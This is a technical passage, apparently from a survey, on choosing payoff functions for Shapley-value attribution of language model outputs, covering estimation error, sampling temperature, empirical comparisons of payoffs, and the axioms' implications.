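Naudot and colleagues tried the four methods on prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease, with each symptom as a player. GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, answered at a temperature of 0.2, and the payoff was the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the new answer and the original one. They took the values from fresh draws as the gold standard and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the other methods' values matched them.

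Cached values agreed most consistently across different numbers of symptoms. Leave-one-out effects fluctuated notably, and results for a window of three symptoms were in between. All the results, including a second set at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, are curves without summary numbers.

The theory predicts this ordering, since fresh and cached draws estimate the same expected values and the other two methods estimate something else. The test is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the gold standard is itself a random result. Comparing two separate runs with fresh draws would have shown how reliable it is. Cosine similarity can also be high for lists of mostly positive numbers even when they differ substantially. If the true values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an equal split among the four symptoms still scores 0.91.

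### How large the error is

Suppose an analyst samples m random orders and estimates each payoff in a marginal contribution by averaging r fresh answers. Let t be the standard deviation of the player's expected contribution across orders, and let s be the standard deviation of a single answer's payoff, which we assume is the same for every coalition. (The earlier standard error formula, which treated payoffs as fixed, used s_i for t.) *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* defines a player's uncertainty as t², which is a property of the game and would exist even if the model always gave the same answer for a given coalition.

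Each contribution is the difference between two payoffs. Averaging r answers gives each payoff an error variance of s²/r, and the variances of independent errors add, which makes 2s²/r. The choice of order adds t². Averaging over m orders divides the total by m:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{t^2 + 2s^2/r}{m}$$

With a fixed budget B = mr, this equals (rt² + 2s²)/B. Since the first term grows with r, one answer per payoff is best, even though each payoff is then less reliable. Repeated answers reduce only the error from randomness in the answers, while new orders also reduce the error from sampling orders. If t = 0.2, s = 0.1 and B = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0077 with 1,000 orders and one answer each, and 0.0205 with 100 orders and ten answers each.

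Covert and Lee found the same in experiments with tabular data, where the randomness came from drawing rows of a dataset. Their regression estimator converged much faster with one random draw per sampled coalition than with payoffs averaged over the data beforehand. The averaged version was too slow to run to convergence.

Long prompts can be an exception, because the software can process a prompt once and then generate several answers from it. With the same t and s, two answers per payoff are better than one if processing the prompt takes more than four times as much compute as generating an answer.

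Noise can also add up over a long prompt. By the formula, a token with no effect (t = 0) has a standard error of 0.0045 with 1,000 orders and s = 0.1. The absolute value of its estimate will average about 0.0036, so 45 such tokens would appear to have a total credit of 0.16. That is about half of the real total if the payoff runs from 0.7 to 1. Shares based on absolute values are therefore risky when the answers are random, even if the estimate for each token looks precise.

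The observed spread of a player's contributions across orders already includes both t and s, so the usual standard error needs no correction for them. However, the standard error excludes any error in the payoffs of the reference and the complete prompt if the analyst draws these once and reuses them in every order. Averaging a few dozen answers for each reduces this error and takes little computation.

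With few players, the analyst may run every coalition once and cache the result. No orders are sampled, so t drops out. A coalition of k other players has weight 1/(n·C(n−1, k)) in the Shapley formula, where C(n−1, k) is the number of such coalitions. Squaring the weights, multiplying by 2s² and adding up gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{2s^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}$$

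For ten players, the sum is 2.32 and the standard deviation is about 0.22s. Drawing fresh answers for each player gives the same standard deviation for any one player, because each coalition appears only once in that player's formula. The extra calls only make the errors of different players independent. It would be better to use them to generate ten answers per coalition and cache the averages, which would lower the standard deviation to 0.07s.

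Even that is more than necessary, because about 86% of the variance comes from the terms k = 0 and k = n − 1. With ten players, these terms involve only 22 of the 1,024 coalitions: the reference, the complete prompt, each player alone, and the prompt with each player removed in turn. Drawing ten answers for each of these coalitions adds 198 calls, less than a fifth of the total, and halves the standard deviation to 0.10s.

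To estimate s, an analyst can run some of the partial prompts repeatedly. Twenty runs give a standard deviation to within about 16%, according to an approximation that Fu and colleagues use. Nearly empty prompts are worth checking separately, since their answers may vary much more than answers to the complete prompt. If a judge grades the answers, inconsistency in its grading also increases s.

Both formulas assume that errors in different payoffs are independent. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) proves that, in general, the variance of a Shapley value depends on the covariances between payoffs. This suggests using the same random numbers to sample the answers with and without a player. If the correlation between the two payoffs is ρ, the term 2s² becomes 2s²(1 − ρ). For a token with no effect on the probabilities, both prompts would produce the same answer and the contribution would be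 exactly zero. The variance probably falls less for tokens that matter, because the answers have little in common once they diverge.

### Temperature zero

Lowering the temperature reduces s. A temperature of τ raises the ratio of two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/τ, so if "Lyon" has a probability of 55% and "Oslo" 45%, a temperature of 0.2 changes these to 73% and 27%. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, also notes that some variability remains at 0.3. At a temperature of zero, decoding is greedy and nearly all the noise disappears.

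The drawback is that the attribution then explains greedy decoding. The table shows the expected contribution of each of the two documents from the earlier greedy decoding example, which make "Lyon" more likely and "Oslo" less likely. The payoff is 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "Oslo".

| Temperature | From 55% to 95% | From 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

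The ranking reverses between temperatures of 1 and 0.2. If users get answers at a temperature of 1, an attribution computed at zero gives no credit to the document that helps them most. The last row is the right one for a program that runs at zero. In general, it makes sense to use the application's temperature and accept the noise.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) presents insensitivity to temperature and other sampling settings as an advantage. Its method, which uses the model's internal calculations, changed by less than 1% on its quality measures across a range of these settings, while methods based on removal, gradients or similarity varied markedly. This stability is useful for explaining the model's probabilities, but an explanation of the answers users receive should vary somewhat with the settings, because the settings change those answers.

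Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable either. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them had the same first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". All 1,000 answers were identical when he used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many prompts it processes at once. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

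Rounding differences have little room to grow in short answers, so they hardly matter for many payoffs. Reasoning models are more affected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect the accuracy of the answers. Teacher forcing avoids this divergence because it fixes every token of the answer. The problem persists in ordinary software, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes models that still give different greedy answers depending on whether they process a prompt alone or with others.

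Many closed models don't allow a temperature of zero. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is off. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. An analyst who requests zero from that model gets no warning that the answers are still random, so it is worth sending the same prompt several times before trusting a cached attribution.

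*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may replace a closed model without changing its name. If this happens during a long calculation, some payoffs come from the old model and some from the new one, and the difference between them is credited to whichever players joined at the time. OpenAI's interface has offered a system fingerprint to help track such changes. Storing an identifier like this with each payoff, where one is available, makes it possible to discard a mixed run. Running the coalitions in random order also helps, because the change then adds noise to all the players' scores instead of favouring a few players.

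## Experiments that compare payoff functions

The examples about Maria use invented numbers, so we can't use them to estimate how much payoff functions disagree on real prompts. Few experiments have measured this. The table lists the main studies that attributed a language model's output under at least two payoff functions.

| Study | Payoffs compared | Attribution method | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
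| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Log probability and five text-based scores | C-LIME and L-SHAP | DistilBART, Flan-T5-Large |
| *RepoShapley* | Log probability, exact match, edit similarity | Exact Shapley values of a simplified game | Code models from 2023 |
| Patel and colleagues | Grade of the whole answer, support for key points | Exact Shapley values | GPT-4.1 nano |
| Ye and Yoganarasimhan | Grades from two judges | Exact Shapley values | GPT-4o |
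| Mohammadi | Probability, log probability and log-odds of a letter | Shapley values from sampled orders | Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Nguyen | Probability, log probability and raw score of a token | Integrated Gradients | OLMoE-1B-7B |

Of the six studies, only Mohammadi's uses a current model, and it compares three scales of the same probability. None of the six compares the log-probability payoff with a similarity payoff using exact Shapley values of the model's own behaviour. Such a study would take little compute, because ten sentences form 1,024 coalitions and an analyst with an open-weight model could compute both payoffs for each. Other recent work varies the estimator instead, as Naudot and colleagues do with a single similarity payoff.

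### How closely the payoffs agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran the broadest comparison for whole answers, using two models that are tiny by current standards. DistilBART (306 million parameters) wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles from the XSUM collection. Flan-T5-Large (770 million) answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD collection.

The six payoffs were the mean log probability per token, the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, BERTScore, BARTScore, the log-odds of entailment, and SUMM, which imitates the SHAP library's substitute for models that return only text.

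Neither attribution method computes exact Shapley values. C-LIME fits a linear regression to prompts with at most three parts missing, with weights that do not make the coefficients Shapley values. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values, but it averages a part's marginal contribution only over prompts in which up to two of its four nearest neighbours are missing. In an article with 50 parts, prompts missing at most two other parts have 6% of the weight in the exact Shapley value. The results therefore describe nearly complete prompts, and agreement between payoffs could be higher or lower under exact values.

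The next table gives the rank correlations between attributions of the same output. Each range covers all the pairs of that kind.

| Task and method | Log probability with a text-based payoff | Two text-based payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, C-LIME | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| Summaries, L-SHAP | 0.40 to 0.57 | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| Questions, C-LIME | 0.37 to 0.39 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Questions, L-SHAP | 0.44 to 0.47 | 0.77 to 0.89 |

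Replacing one text-based payoff with another changes the ranking much less than replacing it with log probability. One likely reason is that the text-based payoffs all score the same new answer, so none of them changes when removing an input sentence leaves the summary unchanged. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Payoff functions that use the explained model's own probabilities can still give different attributions from the log-probability payoff. For the summaries, BARTScore and SUMM both used DistilBART as the scoring model, yet they agreed least with DistilBART's log probability (0.40 to 0.46). They predict the target from a new summary, whereas the log-probability payoff predicts it from the partial article.

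The disagreement may matter less to someone who reads only the top few scores. On the questions, the cosine similarity between log-probability and text-based attributions was 0.77 to 0.86, about twice the rank correlation. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, whereas rank correlation counts every part equally. For example, if four words score 10, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under one payoff and 10, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under another, the cosine is above 0.999 and the rank correlation is 0.2. Both payoffs probably gave high scores to the few words that contain the answer but ranked the many unimportant words differently. On the summaries, where more of the text is relevant, the cosine was 0.53 to 0.72.

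### Perturbation curves

A correlation measures how much two attributions differ, but not which one is better. The usual test for that is a perturbation curve. The analyst ranks the parts of the prompt by score, removes the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plots how much the output changes. A steeper rise means the attribution found parts the model depended on. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide each score by the part's length in tokens before ranking, so that long sentences have no advantage, and stop after removing at least 20% of the tokens.

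The analyst also needs a payoff to measure how much the output changed. For the summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew the curves using log probability, BERTScore and SUMM in turn as this measure. An attribution generally did best when the change was measured with the same payoff used to compute the attribution.

The earlier example shows why. Its players were the fact that Maria was born in Lyon and an instruction to begin the answer with "Maria was born in". A payoff based on word counts ranked the instruction first, while a payoff of 1 for any answer that names Lyon ranked the fact first. The table shows how much each evaluator's score falls when we remove the player that each attribution ranks first.

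| Payoff used for the attribution | Player removed | Drop in word-count similarity | Drop in naming Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Instruction | 0.78 | 0 |
| Naming Lyon | Fact | 0.20 | 1 |

Each attribution scores better than the other when the evaluation uses its own payoff. Both consist of exact Shapley values, so a better test would not show either to be wrong. A perturbation curve can fairly compare two estimators of the same payoff, but when the payoffs differ, choosing the curve's evaluator amounts to choosing between them.

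The results under other evaluators are more informative because an attribution has no such advantage under them. The log-probability attributions did well under all three evaluators, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probability wherever it is available. When log probability was the evaluator, BERTScore came closest to it among the text-based payoffs. Sentence embeddings did similarly, and SUMM did worse. The trends were similar for L-SHAP and for the questions.

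A plausible explanation is that log probability is the more sensitive measure. Suppose that removing either of two sentences makes the original summary less likely without changing what the model writes, but removing both changes the text. Log probability gives each sentence credit even when only that sentence is missing, which would also help predict changes in the text. Still, the evidence comes from averaged curves for two small models.

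Perturbation curves start from the complete prompt and remove only a fifth of it, so they also favour attributions that describe nearly complete prompts. Leave-one-out effects did almost as well as C-LIME and L-SHAP. For Llama-3-8B on the questions, with SUMM as both payoff and evaluator, the area under the curve was 54.9 for leave-one-out, 56.4 for C-LIME and 57.0 for L-SHAP. It was 38.5 for PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP library that removes larger blocks. PartitionSHAP had the largest area in only one of eight combinations of model and dataset, and there it was behind until about 5% of the tokens had been removed.

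On this test, exact Shapley values produced the steepest decline on all three tasks in *SkillShapley* (2026), which attributes an AI agent's performance to blocks of its written instructions. They did better than simpler ways of ranking the blocks. In other settings they could do badly without being wrong, because they depend heavily on prompts with most parts missing.

The choice of evaluator can also change how large a method's lead appears. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked IBM's Granite-3.3-8B to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary the model had written. On CNN/Daily Mail, with log probability as both the payoff and the evaluator, C-LIME had an area of 17.3 and the model's own ranking had 7.1, a ratio of 2.4. With BARTScore in both roles, the areas were 11.9 and 8.9, a ratio of 1.3.

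The attribution method sometimes matters more than the payoff function. C-LIME with BERTScore beat PartitionSHAP with log probability on both tasks, even though log probability was also the evaluation metric.

### What practitioners found convincing

Asking people to judge the attributions avoids having to choose an evaluator. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each participant read a news article, highlighted in colour according to the attribution scores, and DistilBART's summary of it. Participants compared highlights based on log probability with highlights based on BERTScore, once for C-LIME and once for L-SHAP.

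| Question | BERTScore | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Which better explains how the model generated the summary? | 57% | 35% |
| Which do you prefer? | 64% | 31% |

The result was similar for both attribution methods. On the first question, BERTScore led 54.5% to 35.2% with C-LIME and 60.2% to 34.1% with L-SHAP. The remaining participants called the two identical.

The evidence is stronger for preference than for perceived faithfulness. The 95% interval for BERTScore's share was 56% to 71% for preference and 50% to 65% for faithfulness. These intervals are about as wide as 176 independent judgements would give. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant made two judgements, both about the same article, and there were only ten articles.

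More importantly, the participants could not see how the model behaves when part of the article is missing. They could judge only whether the highlighted passages looked like sensible sources for the summary. An attribution can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. It can also be correct but look odd, if the model relied on something a person would ignore. Attributions based on log-probability may well look odd for this reason, because they can credit a phrase that made the exact sentence more likely without adding to its meaning.

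The participants also judged C-LIME more faithful than L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally on the perturbation curves, so perceived and measured faithfulness again differed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures perception and that the automated tests measure faithfulness more directly. The survey is a good reason to choose BERTScore for a tool whose users only need a plausible pointer into a document, but it gives no reason to think that BERTScore explains the model more accurately.

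### Better code and relevant sources

Another standard is whether an attribution helps with a further task. *RepoShapley* uses attribution to train a code-completion model to ignore unhelpful material. For each gap in a file, a search retrieves ten chunks of code from elsewhere in the project. The method scores each chunk by how much it helps the model produce the known solution, then uses the scores to guide which chunks it labels as worth keeping.

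One study tried three payoffs and scored the final completions by edit similarity, which is 100 minus the percentage of characters that would have to change.

| Payoff | Edit similarity of the completions |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the solution | 77.45 |
| Edit similarity to the solution | 78.10 |
| Log probability of the solution | 79.07 |

According to *RepoShapley*, log probability does better than the other two payoffs because it gives partial credit. A chunk that raises the probability of the correct code from 1% to 20% adds 3.0 to the log probability, but adds nothing to the other two payoffs if the model still writes the same wrong code.

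Here the payoff that matched the final measure did not perform best, unlike in most of the perturbation curves. But the gaps are under two points, and they are weak evidence about Shapley values. After scoring the chunks, the method generates code from a list of promising combinations and keeps the one with the highest edit similarity, whichever payoff produced the list. This step probably reduces the differences between payoffs.

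The other reason is that the method never measures how chunks work together when it computes the Shapley values. It adds each chunk to the file on its own, records the effect Δᵢ, and assumes that a coalition has the payoff

$$v(S) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\Bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where β is a positive constant. The Shapley values of this formula are exact, but they must rank the chunks in the same order as the Δᵢ. If chunk i has a larger effect than chunk j, replacing j with i raises the payoff of every coalition that contains only j of the two, so i also has the larger Shapley value. The experiment therefore compares payoffs for measuring chunks one at a time.

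The paper also reports an edit similarity of 82.78 when the combinations come from the Shapley ranking and 74.21 when they come from the Δᵢ ranking. The two rankings are identical, so something else must cause the gap, such as different lists of combinations.

For answers based on documents, an analyst can compare payoff functions against people's judgments of which sources are relevant. On two of the three collections Patel and colleagues used, scoring the support for key points worked better by this standard than grading whole answers.

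On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, all the Shapley methods agreed less with the labels, and Patel and colleagues note that the model had more trouble writing coherent and correct answers there. Relevance labels are a limited test of attribution because when a model does not use a relevant source, an accurate attribution should give that source little credit, which counts as a mistake when scored against the labels.

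### What the model already knows

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a more general limitation of likelihood-based tests. A passage that states what the model already knows, like the encyclopedia article in the earlier example about the capital of France, gets a score near zero, as an irrelevant passage would. A perturbation curve based on log probability cannot reveal this problem, because it also removes text and measures the same probability.

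The experiments tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a nearest-neighbour search over the model's internal representations. The models were Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3.

Two of the tests that Trinh and colleagues ran were based on likelihood. One measured the drop in log probability after removing the top-ranked segments, and the other how well the scores predicted the effects of removing various combinations of segments. ContextCite, which fits a regression to such combinations, predicted these effects best on every model and dataset. AttriBoT, which estimates leave-one-out effects, caused the largest drop from removing one segment in six of the nine main comparisons. Trinh and colleagues conclude that these tests tend to favour methods built on the same principle.

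However, some of the numbers are hard to explain. When only one segment is removed, no ranking can beat one based on exact leave-one-out effects. Yet for Llama on one set of questions, removing ContextCite's top segment caused a drop of 64, while removing AttriBoT's caused a drop of 39. Either AttriBoT's shortcuts were inaccurate there or the methods divided the text differently.

To get away from likelihood, Trinh and colleagues measured whether the model's answers were correct. They used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages, and compared the model's accuracy with all the passages, with none, with only the top-ranked ones and with everything except those. If A stands for accuracy, two fractions describe the top-ranked passages:

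$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{without top}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the passage that TracLLM ranked highest provided 86% of the accuracy gain from all six passages when used alone. Removing it lost only 25% of that gain, presumably because the other passages contained much of the same information. For ContextCite's top passage, the figures were 57% and 7%. TracLLM had the highest geometric mean of the two fractions in seven of nine settings, although removing its top segment never caused the largest drop in log probability among the methods.

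The likelihood tests used other datasets, so the winner may have changed because of the questions rather than the measure. The fractions may also be noisy. For three of the four methods on Llama, every fraction is a multiple of one eighth after rounding, which suggests that the gain in the denominator was very small or coarsely rounded.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Trinh and colleagues changed what each model knew. They trained it further on documents that included the sources of three of the six passages, then attributed its answers again. The old and new rankings overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks. Scores from the three methods based on log probability fell, while those from TokenShapley changed only slightly. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether the model had been trained on each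 passage, but the best method was right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Trinh and colleagues call attributions unfaithful when they give a passage that supports the answer less credit because the model already knows the fact. That standard is reasonable for citations, but the lower score correctly measures what the passage changed.

Using correctness instead of likelihood as the payoff doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because a model that already knows the answer will usually still get it right without the passage. Trinh and colleagues avoid this by measuring sufficiency and necessity on the original model, before the extra training. Someone explaining an ordinary chatbot can't do this, because they have no earlier version that lacks only the relevant fact.

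## What a Shapley value means under each payoff

The table lists what a player's Shapley value measures under each family of payoffs. Every value is an average over partial prompts, relative to the reference.

| Payoff | What a player's value measures | Unit | A positive value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the target answer | How much likelier the player makes that exact text | Log units (0.69 doubles the probability) | The exact text becomes likelier |
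| Log-odds of answer a over answer b | How far the player moves the choice between them | Log units (0.69 doubles the odds) | The choice moves toward a |
| Similarity to the target answer | How much closer the player brings new answers to the target | Points of the chosen measure | Answers become more like the target, good or bad |
| Closeness to the original output distribution | How far the player restores the original probabilities | Points of the chosen distance | The probabilities move closer, in no particular direction |
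| Judge's grade | How much the player improves the answer by the judge's standard | Points of the grading scale | The grade rises |
| Task score | How much the player helps the model succeed | Percentage points of success | The model succeeds more often |

The log scales have the clearest unit. If a player's value is φ, adding the player multiplies the probability (or the odds) by e^φ on average, using the geometric mean over all orders. In the first example about Maria, the value of 4.95 means the fact made the answer "Lyon" about 140 times as likely. A value of 0.2 in cosine similarity can't be translated this way, because how much a difference of 0.2 matters depends on the embedding model and on where on the scale it occurs.

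A large change in log-odds may not change any answers. Mohammadi inserted up to 200 blank lines after the flight question, which made Gemma 4 31B's log-odds vary over a range of 5.19, equivalent to a factor of about 180 in the odds. The probability of the cheaper flight never exceeded one in a thousand, so a user would have seen the same choice almost every time.

### Matching the payoff to the purpose

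When a summary contains an invented fact, the log probability of that phrase is a suitable payoff for finding which part of the source document led to it. The earlier part of the summary is held fixed, and only the document's parts are players. Nguyen notes that the credits then sum to the prompt's contribution given what the model had already written, not to everything that influenced the phrase. The choice of players also affects what the analyst tries to repair. Credit on a sentence of the document is a reason to examine that sentence, but if the model's own earlier words are also players, credit on them is a reason to examine how the model generates text. To test such an attribution, the analyst should rescore the original phrase, since a newly generated summary may not contain it.

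An analyst who wants to know what determined an answer's content needs a payoff that treats paraphrases as equal, such as the proportion of sampled answers that name Lyon as Maria's birthplace. If there are too many answers to check, or too many facts in each, the analyst can instead compare answers using sentence embeddings or entailment in both directions.

Log-odds are the natural payoff for auditing a choice between two options, because the sign of a prompt part's Shapley value shows which option that part favours. If a closed model's probabilities are unavailable, Mohammadi suggests restricting its replies to the two option letters and estimating the probabilities from many samples. This works poorly when one letter is rare. If "B" has a probability of 1%, 100 samples have a 37% chance of containing no "B", which would make the estimated log-odds infinite.

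The axioms are best suited to paying sources. If a company pays its sources the value they add to an answer, efficiency makes the payments sum to exactly that value. Symmetry means equal pay for equal contributions. Additivity means that a source earns the same total whether the company settles two answers together or separately. Someone tracing a phrase needs none of these properties, only a correct ranking of the sentences. The payoff should measure what the company is paying for, such as the graded quality of a summary in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's work. If the payoff were the answer's log probability, the company would also pay a source that misled the model.

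### Do the axioms favour a payoff?

The Shapley axioms apply to any payoff, even a count of the letter "e" in the answer. But they can make more sense for one payoff than for another, and this is clearest for additivity.

The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its successive sentences, so credits for sentences sum to the credit for the text, just as credits for tokens do. Apart from the choice of unit, the logarithm is the only continuous function that turns products of probabilities into sums, so a payoff needs this scale to have the property.

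Adding cosine similarities has no comparable meaning. Suppose the target has two sentences with no words in common, and the model writes them in the opposite order. If similarity is computed from word counts, it is 0 for each pair of sentences in the same position but 1 for the complete texts. Additivity still holds arithmetically, but the sum isn't the score of any text, so there is no obvious reason to want the credits to add up. Averaging the similarities of several answers to the same prompt is easier to defend, provided that equal differences in similarity mean the same thing anywhere on the scale.

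This matters because additivity makes the Shapley value unique. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and much less innocent than the others. Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving null players nothing and everyone else an equal share. In the first example about Maria, that rule would give the instruction 50% under both payoffs, instead of 44% under one and 11% under the other.

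A defender of similarity payoffs can reply that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) discusses Young's 1985 axioms, which replace additivity with strong monotonicity. Under strong monotonicity, if a player's marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, its value must be at least as large too. Equal shares violate this condition because each player's share depends on what the others add. This is a good reply, but it requires that increases in similarity can be compared in size. If a score is meaningful only as a ranking of answers, such comparisons have no basis.

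### Rescaling a similarity score

An analyst can report cosine similarity as an angle, where a cosine of 1 is 0° and a cosine of 0 is 90°. Both measures rank pairs of texts by similarity in the same order, and switching between them loses no information. The following invented example, with three documents as players, shows how much depends on which one is used as the payoff.

| Documents present | Cosine similarity | Angle |
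|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 84.3° |
| A | 0.40 | 66.4° |
| B | 0.20 | 78.5° |
| C | 0.30 | 72.5° |
| A and B | 0.50 | 60.0° |
| A and C | 0.85 | 31.8° |
| B and C | 0.98 | 11.5° |
| All three | 1.00 | 0° |

With the cosine as the payoff, the Shapley values are 0.248 for A, 0.213 for B and 0.438 for C. With the reduction in angle as the payoff, they are 19.6° for A, 23.8° for B and 40.8° for C, so B now ranks above A.

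The difference between two players' values shows when this can happen:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

Without C, document A has a higher payoff than B (0.40 against 0.20), but with C it has a lower one (0.85 against 0.98). The angle enlarges differences near a cosine of 1, so the comparison with C present counts for more. If A had done better in both comparisons, no order-preserving rescaling of the payoffs could have put B ahead. An analyst who has the payoffs of all coalitions can check which parts of a ranking would hold under any such rescaling.

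Probability, log probability and logit can also rank the players differently. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this question for logit models, whose output can be log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. But an analyst can choose probability if they care how often an answer appears, or log probability if they care how many times likelier it becomes. It's hard to think of a similar reason for preferring a cosine to an angle.

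The best way to avoid an arbitrary choice between the cosine and the angle is to tie the similarity score to human judgement. People read a few hundred pairs of answers and decide whether the two answers in each pair mean the same. The analyst then replaces each cosine with the proportion of pairs at that cosine that people judged to mean the same. Starting from the angle would give the same proportions. A high rank correlation with human ratings would not settle the choice, because the cosine and the angle have the same rank correlation. The pairs should also include answers to badly damaged prompts, since many of the payoffs come from those.

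Declaring the payoff in advance is a weaker remedy, but it can be sufficient. Mohammadi recommends writing down the players and the replacement for missing words before the model answers any prompt, so that nobody can pick the version that gives the result they want. If the plan also fixes the similarity measure and its scale, an analyst can compare two prompts by the same rule, and publishers can agree to payments based on it. The ranking of the documents would still depend partly on the plan.

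### When the payoff is to blame

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) instead attributes the problem to the payoff function. Its example is a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. Both features are 1 in the input to be explained. SHAP's payoff for a set of features is the average output when those features keep their input values and the others vary.

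| Known features | Average output | Is an output of 1 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | No (0) |
| Feature 1 | 1 | Yes (1) |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 | No (0) |
| Both | 1 | Yes (1) |

With the average output as the payoff, feature 1 adds 0.25 when it joins first and subtracts 0.25 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 has a Shapley value of 0.25. Yet feature 1 determines the output by itself, and changing feature 2 alone does not change the output.

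Létoffé and colleagues propose a payoff of 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets all the credit. Adding a feature can never lower this payoff, so contributions can't cancel, and a value of zero always means the feature was irrelevant. Rescaling doesn't affect the payoff either, because it depends only on whether the output stays the same.

A milder alternative payoff is the probability that the output stays the same. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, and the alternative never did. They warn that this payoff can still mislead for classifiers with only two classes.

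*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the reply that Shapley values and guarantees measure different things. It answers that supporters of Shapley values had promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. In the two-feature example, the 0.25 is correct as a statement about averages, since knowing feature 2 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1.25, but it is a bad explanation of why the output is 1.

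It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared the rankings from the guarantee payoff with SHAP's on eleven datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the top-ranked features ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers, so the paper's description of "essentially no correlation" seems too strong.

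The guarantee payoff is also hard to use for prompts. If any text can replace a missing part, the replacement could be "Ignore everything else and answer Oslo". No incomplete prompt then guarantees the answer, so only the complete prompt has a payoff of 1, and all players get equal credit. The analyst therefore has to limit the replacements, for example to other plausible prices, and test a sample of them. If 5% of the allowed replacements change the answer, a random sample of twenty has a 36% chance of including none of them.

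### What the values explain

Kumar and colleagues argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, which may be a number no real case would receive. For a prompt, the comparison is with the model's response to the reference, such as a row of underscores, and few people want to know why an answer differs from that. A log-odds payoff helps because it lets the analyst name the alternative answer, but the comparison still depends on the reference.

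Kumar and colleagues also point out that people prefer necessary causes. In one example, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People would cite the temperature as the cause, and Kumar and colleagues think that dividing the credit among all three causes conflicts with this preference. The conflict looks smaller once we compute the values, because for a beetle with both mutations, the temperature gets two thirds of the credit and each mutation gets one sixth.

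Their objection about redundant features is harder to answer. Suppose feature A adds 4 to the payoff on its own and 1 when B is already present, so its Shapley value is 2.5. If the analyst also lists a feature C that always equals B, and the payoff fills in missing features from known ones, A's value falls to 2, although the model behaves the same on real data. Two auditors checking a model for discrimination could therefore report different results if only one of them lists a perfect proxy for a protected characteristic as a separate feature. Stating a fact twice in a prompt has a similar effect, whichever payoff the analyst uses.

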